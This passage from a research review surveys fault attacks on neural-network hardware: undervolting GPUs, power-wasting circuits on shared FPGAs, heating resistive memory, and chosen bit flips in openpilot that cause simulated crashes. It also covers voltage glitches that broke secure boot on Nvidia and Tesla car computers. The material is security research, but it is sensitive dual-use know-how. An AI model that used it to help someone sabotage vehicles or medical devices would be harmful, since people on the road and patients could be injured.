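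The attackers could also choose the label. They tried to turn each digit into each other digit, with 100 attempts per pair, and succeeded 67.9% of the time with LeNet-5. Zero was the hardest label to produce, at 56.7%. None of the physical attacks in the previous section let an attacker freely choose the label on an unaltered network. In *Lightning*, the later journal version, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report the same rate for chosen labels and a somewhat larger average loss of accuracy, 69.1% instead of 64.5%.

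The comparison convincingly shows that aimed faults do more damage than random ones, but how much more is less certain. Qiu and colleagues describe the random test only as uncontrolled, so the two tests may also have differed in the number of faults. The aimed attack is also demanding to prepare, because the attacker needs the network's structure and weights to find the sensitive activations, and trial runs to time the faults. Since he is supposed to have no access to the victim's model, he would need a copy, which he could get if the victim uses a publicly available network. Even with this preparation, the real faults did less damage than the team had predicted from simulations, because their timing was imprecise.

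### Voltage controls that are still open

Some vendors have disabled all software access to voltage and frequency scaling, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, but others have not. In their August 2026 paper, Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an NVIDIA RTX 3090 with MSI Afterburner, an ordinary tuning program for graphics cards. That is an older consumer card, so the experiment is weak evidence about the chips in cars and cameras.

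A driver that limits voltage and clock speed, like the one on NVIDIA's Jetson modules, may not be enough. Qiu and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the server can bypass the driver's checks, so the chip's hardware would have to enforce safe pairs of voltage and clock speed. Anyone assessing a product would need to find out where its chip enforces the limit.

Locking voltage controls would also not prevent other software attacks. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* describes GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack that flips bits in a GPU's memory without changing its power settings. NVIDIA's suggested remedy, error-correcting code, can slow machine learning by up to 10%.

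### A neighbour on the same FPGA

An FPGA is large enough to hold circuits from several users at once. The circuits can be separate in every logical respect and still share one power supply. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, give the usual formula for how far the voltage falls when a circuit draws current:

voltage drop = I × R + L × (change in I / time)

The voltage drop across the supply wiring is IR + L(dI/dt), where I is the current, R is the wiring's resistance, and L is its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. If R is 1 milliohm and L is 10 picohenries, a steady 5 amperes lowers the voltage by 5 mV, but switching those 5 amperes on within a nanosecond lowers it by another 50 mV. An attacker can therefore lower the voltage more with a sudden burst of activity than with a constant load.

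A power waster is a circuit built to disturb a chip's voltage or temperature by drawing a lot of power. The simplest kind consists of thousands of ring oscillators, loops of logic that keep reversing their own output, spread across the chip. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) cites an experiment in which ring oscillators in a quarter of an FPGA's logic cells were enough to cause faults. Amazon's cloud service guards against ring oscillators, according to the survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022), but other power wasters pass the standard design checks.

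In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) used a power-wasting circuit to attack a digit classifier. They tested the attack on a PYNQ-Z1 development board, which stood in for a cloud FPGA. The victim's part of the chip ran LeNet-5 with 8-bit numbers and classified 96.17% of MNIST digits correctly. The attacker's part contained a voltage sensor and the power waster, which took up about 15% of the chip's logic. The attacker knew nothing about the network's design and could not see its inputs or outputs.

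The attacker could use the sensor to obtain much of this missing information. Each layer of a network draws current in its own pattern. Convolutional layers cause larger voltage fluctuations than pooling layers, and the voltage fluctuates little between layers. The attacker could observe these fluctuations while the classifier worked normally, learn when each layer ran, and then trigger the power waster during a chosen layer.

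The second convolutional layer was the most vulnerable, with accuracy falling by up to 14%, to about 82%, after 4,500 bursts of power. The first convolutional layer is smaller and finishes sooner, so the attacker had time for fewer bursts. The first fully connected layer takes the longest, but the same number of bursts did much less damage. Bursts at random times were the least effective.

Luo and colleagues tested the FPGA's multiplying circuits separately to find out why. Designers often run these circuits at twice the speed of the rest of the chip, leaving little time to spare. Under attack, some circuits returned the previous result because the new one was late, while others returned values with no obvious pattern. The team suggests that the long sums in a fully connected layer absorb many of the late results, while convolutional layers get more of the errors with no obvious pattern.

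This is a weak effect for so much effort. After thousands of bursts, the classifier still classified more than 80% of digits correctly, whereas a single well-placed clock glitch reduced the accuracy of similar networks to chance. In *Neighbors From Hell* (2020), Boutros, Hall and colleagues had found that their strongest power waster did not reduce the accuracy of an ImageNet photograph classifier at all as long as the accelerator ran at its safe clock speed. The victim's timing margin may explain much of the difference between the two studies. On the FPGA boards that Salami and colleagues undervolted, the guardband was 280 mV, and a neighbour would have to overcome a similar margin.

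An attacker can also target the weights. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes power wasters that corrupt a neighbour's model so that it makes either arbitrary errors or ones the attacker chooses.

Observing the voltage of another user's circuit on a shared FPGA is easier than disturbing it. Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, recovered pictures of handwritten digits from voltage estimates on several FPGAs, including those in Amazon's cloud. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) extends this to ImageNet photographs, though in a simplified laboratory set-up with an amplified signal. If a city processed video on a shared FPGA, an attacker might therefore be able to recover images from the video before being able to reduce the classifier's accuracy.

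### A neural network that wastes power

Xu and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology hid a power waster inside a neural network whose weights and activations have only two possible values. On random inputs, the network's power use looks normal. The attacker then alternates between two pictures trained to make as many circuits as possible switch from one picture to the next, which makes the shared voltage dip. The design passed the FPGA maker's checks because it uses the same circuits as an ordinary accelerator. The harmful part is in the weights and pictures, which the attacker can load later.

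They measured the effect on two FPGA boards, but they attacked an adder and AES, a widely used encryption method, rather than a classifier. On the smaller board, one copy of the network corrupted 19.5% of encryptions. On the larger board, the average share of corrupted encryptions rose from 2.8% with one copy to 65.2% with five and 99.5% with eight. With only a few copies, the share depended heavily on their distance from the victim circuit.

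These rates don't carry over directly to a classifier, which can tolerate many wrong bits, whereas a single one spoils an encrypted message. A victim with more spare time in each clock cycle would also make fewer errors. But a classifier is an easier target in one respect. To extract the key, Xu and colleagues needed errors confined to a single byte at a particular step, and with eight copies running, only 1.1% of encryptions had such an error. An attacker who only wants wrong labels doesn't need that precision and could run all eight copies.

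### Heating a neighbour's memory cells

Weights stored in resistive memory drift when warm, so one user of a shared chip could try to damage another user's network with heat. Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack in *PHANTOM*. The attacker rents some of the chip's tiles, which are blocks of memory cells that also do the arithmetic, and loads them with a network that uses as much power as possible.

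Their model describes how well a cell conducts in its "on" state compared with its "off" state, at a temperature T in kelvins:

on / off = 20 − 0.1 × (T − 300)

The ratio is 20 at 300 K (27 °C) and 15 at 350 K (77 °C), so a cell that is fully on passes a quarter less current at the higher temperature and the sums come out too small. On a real chip, the team measured a 40% fall in the ratio between 300 and 400 K, compared with 50% in the model, so the simulation may somewhat overstate the damage. The temperatures and accuracy figures come entirely from simulation.

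The table shows the worst case, in which the attacker holds 80% of the tiles and sets every weight and input to its maximum. The victim's network sorts small photographs into ten classes.

| Victim's network | Attacker's tiles | Added heat | Accuracy before | Accuracy during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 164 of 205 | over 30 degrees | 93.1% | 54.6% |
| DenseNet40 | 272 of 340 | over 50 degrees | 86.9% | 17.8% |
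| VGG8 | 56 of 70 | about 15 degrees | 85.9% | 81.6% |

The attacker's share is the same in each row, but a larger chip gives the attacker more tiles to heat. Accuracy fell substantially only when the attacker held at least half of the tiles, and maximum inputs to the first layer alone caused no measurable heating. A chip with two stacked layers was more vulnerable if the victim's layer was farther from the heat sink. Operators could rule out the worst case by never renting most of a chip to one customer. The attack also requires a service that shares resistive-memory accelerators between customers, and Bommana and colleagues describe such sharing as a proposal from recent research.

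### Which systems meet the conditions

These attacks could affect a server that processes city video only under certain arrangements. An attack through the shared power supply requires the operator to put another customer's circuits on the same FPGA. In 2020, Moini and colleagues described this kind of sharing as a concept researchers were exploring, and Luo and colleagues left commercial cloud FPGAs to future work. A city that rents a whole FPGA or owns its server does not share the FPGA with another customer.

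The GPU attack requires control of the server instead. On an ordinary server, an attacker with that control can replace the model or falsify the results, which is simpler and more reliable than causing faults. Voltage faults are useful to the attacker mainly when the server protects a customer's memory from the server's operator, as in the *Lightning* scenario. A hospital that sends heart recordings to a cloud classifier would be in the same position as the city.

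Smaller devices near the cameras can be shared too. Xu and colleagues include in their threat model systems-on-chip on which separate programs each use part of the FPGA. A roadside computer that counted traffic for one contractor and read number plates for another might fit that description if both contractors could load their own circuits.

A car computer or wearable heart monitor that runs only its maker's code does not share its hardware with hostile programs. An attacker has to break in first and then gain permission to change power settings or load a circuit. Causing faults would then be worthwhile mainly in a car that checks a signature on its software and model. Allowing outside apps on the driving chip would give an attacker an easier way in, but the attacker would still have to disturb the classifier from an app without special privileges. None of these experiments did that on a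 conventional processor.

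## What computing faults do to a simulated car

A wrong label causes harm only if it changes how the car moves. Several teams have studied this effect in driving simulators, where they can corrupt the software and let the car crash. They all created the errors in software, not by lowering a chip's voltage or heating it.

### From one wrong frame to the brakes

Driving software usually combines information from several camera frames before it acts. A detector labels the objects in each frame, and a tracker links these detections across frames to estimate each object's position and speed. A planner then chooses a path around the objects, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

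Trackers wait before they add a new object and before they drop an old one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended waits of 0.2 seconds to add an object and 2 seconds to drop one, or 6 and 60 frames for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. A phantom that appears in one frame therefore never reaches the planner, and a real car that the detector misses for one frame stays on the planner's map. The paper estimates that an attacker who only hides an object from the detector needs a success rate of at least 98% to make the tracker drop it.

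Tracking can also prolong an error. The tracker predicts each object's next position from its earlier movement, so a detection in a slightly wrong place can lead to a wrong estimate of the object's speed. On recorded drives, Jia and colleagues needed to alter a vehicle's detected position in only two or three consecutive frames on average to send its predicted path off course. The altered positions were carefully chosen, unlike those a random fault would produce.

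How long an error lasts matters because the car keeps moving. Suppose a car travels at 35 mph (15.65 metres per second) and is 50 metres from a stationary vehicle when its perception fails. It keeps its speed until the error ends, then brakes hard at 6 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it needs 15.65² / (2 × 6), or 20.4 metres, to stop.

| Length of the error at 30 frames a second | Distance travelled | Gap left | Room to spare after braking |
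|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.03 s) | 0.5 m | 49.5 m | 29.1 m |
| 6 frames (0.2 s) | 3.1 m | 46.9 m | 26.5 m |
| 60 frames (2 s) | 31.3 m | 18.7 m | none; 1.7 m too short |

The two-second error ends in a collision at about 16 km/h. At a motorway speed of 33.5 metres per second, the car would cover 67 metres in those two seconds and hit the vehicle without braking. A tracker with the recommended settings could keep tracking a vehicle through a gap of just under two seconds, but only if it had already added the vehicle before the error began. A radar that still detects the vehicle, or a driver watching the road, could also start the braking earlier.

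### Which errors cause collisions

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information about other vehicles that the control software receives, and left out the classifier. Their simulated car had to cross a street without traffic lights while five other vehicles had the right of way. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with them. About 1% of the crossings without injected errors ended in a collision.

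The table compares the odds of a collision with and without injected errors. The odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision.

| What the control software received | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle missing | 5.2 times higher |
| Part of the view blind | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
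| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same factor | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Missing a real vehicle was more dangerous than detecting a phantom one. It is also harder to cause with the tracker settings above, since erasing an object takes 60 bad frames and creating a false one takes only 6.

Longer errors caused more collisions. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Intermittent errors raised the odds by a factor of 2.3, and errors that lasted the whole run raised them by a factor of 3.9.

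The figure for lasting errors understates the danger because most of the runs it covers contained no error. The software decided at random, once per run, whether the error would occur, with a probability set between 1 and 50%. On average, about 18% of the runs contained one. If the other runs crashed at the normal rate of about 1%, the runs with an error must have crashed roughly one time in five or six. Few runs at the 1 and 5% settings contained an error, which helps explain why those settings had no measurable effect on collisions, while the 50% setting multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5.

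Nascimento and colleagues also found that the car passed other traffic 1.6 metres closer on average with the error module on. That result is hard to attribute to the errors, because the reduction was almost as large at an error probability of 1% as at 50%. The collision results don't have this problem, but they come from one intersection and simplified control software. At that intersection, the effect of an error depended on which vehicle it involved. Hiding the first crossing vehicle, or adding a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds of a collision by about six, while doing the same with the third vehicle cut them to a quarter.

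### Late and lost frames

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software ran on an NVIDIA Jetson module while a workstation simulated the road. The paper's main aim was to have a language model write such tests, but its reference runs also measured the effect of lost camera frames. The car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when the module lost 1% of its frames, 74% at 5% and 55% at 10%. Following another vehicle was much easier, with 94% success even when 10% of frames were lost.

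These cameras delivered 10 frames a second, so a 5% loss means one missing frame every two seconds on average. That loss caused a quarter of the overtaking attempts to fail, though some of the failures may have been abandoned manoeuvres rather than crashes. Losing a single frame can therefore be harmful, especially when the camera is slow and other vehicles are close.

Heat could cause this kind of failure too, because a Jetson module that slows itself down when hot may have to skip frames or act on old ones. Neither Yuan and Kurdahi nor Nascimento and colleagues heated a chip, so it is unknown how many frames a hot module would lose in traffic.

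Yuan and Kurdahi also describe runs with one, three or five bit flips in the processor's registers. The flips did the least damage in the perception software, more in the planning software and the most in the control software, because its commands go straight to the steering and pedals. A low supply voltage can affect any program running on the chip, so if perception and control share one, someone who tampers with its voltage to fool the classifier may do more harm through the controller.

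### Five thousand random faults without a hazard

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two complete self-driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, in simulated traffic. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none created a safety hazard. About 1.9% of the single-bit faults silently changed a driving command, but the systems recovered every time. In 7.4% of the injections the computer crashed or froze, which the researchers expected a backup system to handle. If the trials were independent, zero hazards in 5,000 is compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about 0.06%.

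They give three reasons for this resilience. The software recalculates everything 60 to 100 times a second, so correct values soon replace wrong ones. It also blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones and smooths its commands, which dampens sudden jumps. Finally, most driving situations leave room for error.

To find the exceptions, Jha and colleagues used the same subtraction as in the braking example:

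safety margin = free distance − stopping distance

A statistical model of the driving software was used to predict which faults would turn a positive margin negative. Each candidate fault set an output of the software to its minimum or maximum. The model selected 561 of the 98,400 candidates in less than four hours, and 460 of those caused a hazard in the simulator.

All 460 cases came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes, or 0.9%. In one, another car changed lanes on a motorway and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. The injected fault then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided. Had the same fault occurred a moment earlier, the margin would still have been 20 metres. Timing explains only part of the difference from the random trials, however, because replacing a whole output with an extreme value is a more severe fault than flipping one bit.

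### One damaged weight

Fast recalculation does not protect against a wrong weight, because the error persists from frame to frame. In the 2024 paper *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues damaged one weight at a time in two driving networks and let each network drive on a curved road in CARLA, an open-source simulator.

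The first network, Learning by Cheating, is a research system that drives without human help. It turns the camera image into five points the car should pass through. The second network is part of openpilot, a driver assistance system from comma.ai that supports more than 250 car models and needs a driver to supervise it. This network estimates the lane lines, the position of the vehicle ahead and a suitable path.

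Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in a single weight, because standard error-correcting memory can detect a two-bit error but not repair it. They chose the weight either at random or from the 50 that most affect the network's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| System and damaged weight | Following too closely | Leaving the lane dangerously | Collision | Control returned to driver |
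|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, random | no vehicle ahead | 5.9 | 5.9 | no driver |
| Learning by Cheating, top 50 | no vehicle ahead | 14 | 14 | no driver |
| openpilot, random | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 21.4 |
| openpilot, top 50 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 0.5 | 18.3 |

Without a fault, neither system had a hazard or a collision. Every hazard in Learning by Cheating led to a crash, because it has no alerts or safety checks. Openpilot often detected a problem, usually because its planner could not find a workable path, and handed control to the driver. Counting a handover as a success assumes that the driver reacts in time, but Nascimento and colleagues point out that people who supervise automation often lose concentration and react late.

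Schmedding and colleagues tested a protection called Ranger on Learning by Cheating. Ranger records the range of activations in fault-free runs and clips any value outside it. For damaging faults in two earlier layers, it reduced the crash rate from 100% to zero. It barely helped with faults in two of the last layers, where the crash rate stayed at 100% in one and fell from 85% to 78% in the other. A clipped value is still wrong, and this close to the output there are no later layers to correct it.

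### Two chosen bits

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest crash rates. Its method, STAFI, searches for the two weight bits that push openpilot's predicted path farthest in a chosen direction. It then flips them when that movement is dangerous, for example when the car is already close behind another.

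Each simulated drive in CARLA began at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and lasted up to a minute. The four scenarios were a curved road, traffic slowing to 20 mph at an intersection, traffic stopping for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. The five types of fault made the car accelerate, steer left, steer right, or accelerate while steering to either side. Twenty repetitions of each combination gave 4 × 5 × 20 = 400 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

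| Outcome | No fault | Random bits, dangerous moment | Searched bits, random moment | Searched bits, dangerous moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 0 | 0.5 | 31 | 42.25 |
| Leaving the lane | 1 | 1 | 68 | 76 |
| Forward collision | 0 | 0 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Side collision | 0 | 0 | 59 | 61 |

When faults hit search-selected bits at a dangerous moment, 342 of the 400 runs ended in a collision. Faults in random bits caused no collisions, and the lane-departure rate was 1%, the same as without any fault.

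The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing of the fault. The bits found by the search caused a collision in 80.5% of runs when the fault began at a random moment and in 85.5% when it began at a dangerous one. This differs from the results of Jha and colleagues, whose harmful faults depended heavily on the scene. A damaged weight stays damaged, so it can still affect the car at the next dangerous moment. STAFI's random moments were also not fully random, because they came from a part of the drive when the car was moving fast and close to others.

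Faults that steered the car were the most destructive. Faults in bits chosen to steer the car right made it leave its lane in every run, after an average of 1.3 seconds, and caused side collisions in 87.5% of runs, after an average of 2.9 seconds. A supervising driver would have to notice and correct the swerve within that time. Faults in bits chosen only for acceleration caused forward collisions in 43.75% of runs and no side collisions.

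One weakness of the comparison with random bits is that Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, while the search could also flip the more dangerous exponent bits. Truly random flips would sometimes hit an exponent. The earlier openpilot tests suggest that this difference does not change the conclusion much. In those tests, both flips fell in the same weight, so at least one must have hit a bit other than the sign bit, yet flips in randomly chosen weights caused a collision in only 0.1% of runs.

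The main experiment used openpilot 0.8.9, an old version. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of it on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. In two scenarios, with bits chosen for acceleration, the car followed too closely in 35% of runs, left its lane in 50% and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. There were no side collisions. The newer version is vulnerable too, although the smaller test gives little evidence of whether it is safer than the old one.

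Neither version provides direct evidence about a road-sign classifier. Openpilot's network outputs distances, speeds and positions, so an error in its last layers directly changes those values, whereas a classifier can still output the correct label after such an error. Openpilot's crash rates may therefore be higher than those that faults of the same size would cause through a sign classifier.

### What a voltage dip would hit instead

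The probability that tampering causes a crash is the product of two factors:

P(crash) = P(the damaging fault occurs) × P(crash, given that fault)

STAFI flips its chosen bits in software, which sets the first factor to 100%, and measures the second at about 86%. A voltage dip or heat source does not target specific bits. The openpilot network that Schmedding and colleagues tested has about 186 million weight bits, so two random flips would hit one particular pair about once in 17 quadrillion attempts. Many other pairs may also be dangerous, so the random-weight tests are a better guide to undirected damage. Those tests produced about one collision per thousand runs in openpilot and 59 per thousand in Learning by Cheating.

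These rates don't estimate the risk from a physical attack either, because it may damage far more than one weight. The electromagnetic pulse that Breier, Kučerák and Hou fired at a memory chip flipped more than two million bits. If each randomly damaged weight independently had a 5.9% chance of crashing Learning by Cheating, ten of them would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.941¹⁰). Real errors would interact, and heavy damage might make openpilot hand over to the driver more often, so the crash rate in a real attack could be higher or lower.

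Low voltage also causes different faults from the ones in these simulations, because it mostly corrupts the arithmetic rather than the stored weights. These errors would continue while the voltage stays low but change from frame to frame, and the tracker and planner might filter out some of them. None of the five fault-injection studies simulated this. They show that a persistent error in a driving network can cause a crash within seconds, but not how likely voltage or heat tampering is to cause one. Lowering the voltage of a board like Yuan and Kurdahi's while it drives a simulated car would measure how often low voltage leads to a crash. They estimate that their test hardware costs less than 5,000 dollars.

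## Evidence from vehicles, city equipment and medical devices in use

In the driving simulations, researchers wrote the initial error into the software. On real car hardware, researchers have tampered with the supply voltage itself, but to bypass the computer's startup security checks. Teams at the Technical University (TU) of Berlin did this to an Nvidia automotive chip in 2021 and to two of Tesla's car computers in 2023. Each time, the voltage glitch let the attackers run their own software or read protected data. None of these attacks made a driving network mislabel an object.

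### Why the attackers aimed at start-up

A car computer starts in stages, and each program checks the next one's digital signature before loading it, up to the operating system. Engineers call this secure boot. The signature is a number that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the program. The first program is part of the chip, so the maker can hardly change it after manufacture.

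Each check ends in a decision to continue or stop. If a glitch makes the processor skip that decision, altered software passes the check, and the attacker can then remove the later checks. The same kind of instruction skip ended the softmax loop on small microcontrollers, but here the attacker can restart the computer and try again as often as necessary.

Voltage glitching had been used on car electronics before the Berlin work. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study in which researchers from the security company Riscure and VU University Amsterdam used voltage glitches to copy protected software out of car control units.

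### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, a system-on-chip that Nvidia introduced in 2016, on a Jetson TX2 developer module rather than in a car. Mercedes and Hyundai have used the chip for infotainment. According to the hardware history in *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, Tesla used it in the 2016 and 2017 versions of the computer for Autopilot, its driver assistance system. Tesla replaced it with its own chip in 2019.

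The chip contains a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. It accepts a program over a cable and runs it without checking its signature. In finished products, fuses (tiny switches that the maker can set only once) disable this loader. Bittner and colleagues glitched the supply voltage of the small processor that starts the rest of the chip, so that it misread the fuses and enabled the loader. They then ran their own program with the highest privileges and copied the chip's start-up code and the keys that decrypt the next stage.

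Bittner and colleagues needed physical access and a soldering iron, and had to remove parts from the board, but the equipment was cheap. Once they had tuned the attack, it usually worked within seconds. They therefore argue that an implant, a small hidden circuit, could repeat the glitch every time the car starts without the driver noticing a delay. Such implants already exist for the Nintendo Switch game console, which uses the previous chip in the series. They also warn that altered software could change how a car reacts to people in its way or make the dashboard show a wrong speed, though they did not test this.

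Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the tested X2 chip and earlier ones were vulnerable. It also told the team that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, but the team did not test this claim. Cars with the X2 remain vulnerable because a software update can't easily correct the chip's built-in start-up code. Nvidia already knew about most of the software defences that experts recommend. Bittner and colleagues found them in leaked start-up code for an updated version of the previous chip, but the X2 lacked them.

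### Tesla's infotainment computer

In newer Teslas, an AMD processor runs the central screen, and the driving network runs on a separate board in the same housing. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) glitched the AMD chip's supply voltage while its security processor was checking the key used to verify all later software. The security processor accepted a substitute key, which let the team alter each boot stage up to the operating system.

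The researchers had in mind an attacker who owns the car and may want to use paid features for free or repair the car independently. Full control of the infotainment system let them change some of the car's settings, and they tried to switch on the heated rear seats that Tesla sells as an upgrade. They also extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers, along with call logs, calendar entries, visited locations and Wi-Fi passwords. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports their claim that the attack could also enable Tesla's most advanced driving package, which they had not yet tested.

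Even if that worked, it would switch on an existing function without changing its network. The gateway, a separate controller, stores the settings and accepts changes to the protected ones only with a valid signature. Tesla told the team that a 2022 software release had moved the seat heaters into the protected group.

The altered software lasts only until the infotainment system restarts, so an attacker has to repeat the glitch after each restart or install an implant. According to Werling and colleagues, Tesla was "relieved" about this and did not comment on the stolen credentials. The researchers had warned AMD of the weakness in 2021. They say no software update can remove it, but they also praise Tesla's start-up security as a good example for others.

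### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, three of the same researchers presented an attack on the computer that runs the driving network. Their abstract, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), reports that they gained full control of the operating system and extracted program code, user data and the unique key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers.

Tesla's driving chip has a security unit that checks all other software and has its own power supply line. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes how researchers glitched the voltage on this line so that the unit accepted a recovery version of the operating system that allows remote login. They needed several months to adapt the board. Some of the stored data stayed encrypted, but the rest included a deleted video of the previous driver that the computer had not overwritten.

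Their tools cost about 600 euros and the board came from a scrapped car, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, a reposted article from the German magazine Stern. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* adds that they bought the board from a local scrap dealer. For a popular car model, scrapyards can thus supply the identical practice board that Hommes and colleagues assumed.

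Keysight calls the method basic and claims that any professional hardware laboratory could repeat the result with modern test equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the group's later results are consistent with it. On the next generation of the Autopilot computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023, Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. At their reported pace of 33 attempts a second, that is one success about every six seconds on average. They tested a single chip, and another might behave differently.

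They found no new protection against glitches in this generation. The computer was already on the market by the time of the December presentation, so this finding is weak evidence of how Tesla reacted to the presentation.

The researchers did not think drivers had to worry. Aussiedlerbote reports that they pointed out that an attacker would have to remove the computer carefully and then put it back together with the glitching equipment.

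### From a glitch at start-up to a wrong label

An attacker who controls a driving computer's operating system may be able to cause misclassification indirectly, by altering the camera image before the network receives it, replacing the network's weights, or changing the label before it reaches the planner. While the car drives, the supply voltage is normal and the chip computes correctly, but it runs the attacker's program or model.

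A retrained model would give an attacker far more control than a fault during inference. The attacker would not have to keep the voltage within a 30 mV window or time the fault to a single clock cycle. The model could read every sign correctly except stop signs, which it could miss in every frame. It would therefore also defeat a tracker that drops an object only after 60 frames without detecting it.

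The Berlin researchers did not go that far, and Tesla's newer computer also protects the weights with encryption. The car downloads them encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside the neural accelerator's protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues say an attacker can extract the key to the weights, though the chip's deeper root key seems to be safe. With the weight key, someone could read the network and might be able to encrypt an altered version that the chip would accept. They mention no such attempt in their slides. The board also has two driving chips, so if these compare their results, an attacker would have to alter both.

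Stolen weights could do harm even if nobody replaces them. Qiu and colleagues needed a copy of the network to inject targeted faults into graphics chips, and a copy also makes adversarial examples easier to design. Kühnapfel and colleagues name research into adversarial attacks as one use of their access. An attacker could glitch a scrapped board at home, study its network and prepare a road-sign sticker to fool other cars of the same model, without touching those cars. It is unknown whether such stickers would work better than the ones Wang and colleagues tested on the road, which mostly failed.

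An attacker can also gain this control through software flaws. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs of Tesla* (2018) describes a remote attack that used such flaws to reach the Autopilot computer and get around its signature check. For someone who wants to cause a crash, a remote attack is far more attractive than one that requires dismantling the car. But a maker can fix a software flaw with an update sent to every car, as Werling and colleagues note, and it can't fix a weakness in the chip that way. As makers improve their software, attackers who can get at the hardware have more reason to use glitches.

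### Car computers that failed by accident

Recall reports show how car computers behave when power or temperature faults occur without an attacker. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla describes a fault that could affect 239,382 cars. When some of these cars powered up, a current flowed backwards and short-circuited the car computer, and drivers lost the rear-view camera image. A combination of certain software and hardware versions caused the fault, and cold weather made it more likely.

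Tesla noticed the problem in November 2024, when it had to replace more computers than usual. By the end of December it had counted 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, and it knew of no collisions or injuries. It estimated that 2% of the recalled cars, or nearly 4,800, had the defect. A software update that changed the power-up sequence prevented further damage, so the earlier software had unintentionally helped to create the electrical condition that destroyed the hardware.

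Overheating led to an earlier recall of 129,960 Teslas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022) explains that the infotainment processor could get too hot while the car was fast-charging or preparing to do so. The processor then slowed down or restarted, making the central screen lag or go blank. Drivers could lose the rear-view picture, the warning symbols and the controls for choosing a gear or clearing the windscreen. Tesla again sent out a software update, which improved how the car manages the processor's temperature.

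The overheated processor slowed down first, as the specifications of NVIDIA's Jetson modules would suggest. It was not running a driving network, however, so the recall can't show whether one would have made silent errors before slowing down. Recall files also over-represent visible failures, because drivers report blank screens but would rarely report that the car briefly mistook one sign for another.

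Perception software can cause accidents without any electrical fault. Hyundai recalled vehicles in 2026 because their automatic emergency braking could react too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* traces the problem to the front camera's software, which Hyundai had tuned too cautiously. Consumer Reports (2026) counts 376 reports, four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. The collisions in the fault-injection studies, by contrast, took place in a simulator. A mechanic examining a car that brakes for no reason therefore has good grounds to suspect the software and little reason to measure the supply voltage.

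### What tampering would leave behind

The recalls describe accidents, and the Berlin attacks took place on workbenches, so neither shows how often someone has tampered with a classifier in use, if anyone has. A lack of known cases would be reassuring only if investigators could recognise one, and several things make that difficult.

Files and camera recordings can look normal after a fault during inference. To tell tampering from a rare mistake, an investigator would need a record of the network's output and of the chip's voltage, clock and temperature at that moment.

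Crash investigators may also be unable to get the data a car did record. In an abstract from the Chaos Computer Club, researchers complain that Autopilot's security keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes. The researchers recovered such data by glitching the computer. Protections that make tampering harder can therefore also hide it from everyone except the maker.

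Makers do collect some evidence. In the 2025 recall, Tesla used alerts sent by its cars to find computers with signs of a short circuit. But an alert designed for a short circuit may not react to a brief voltage dip that leaves the computer running. Tesla first noticed the problem through a rise in computer replacements, which a single tampered car would not cause.

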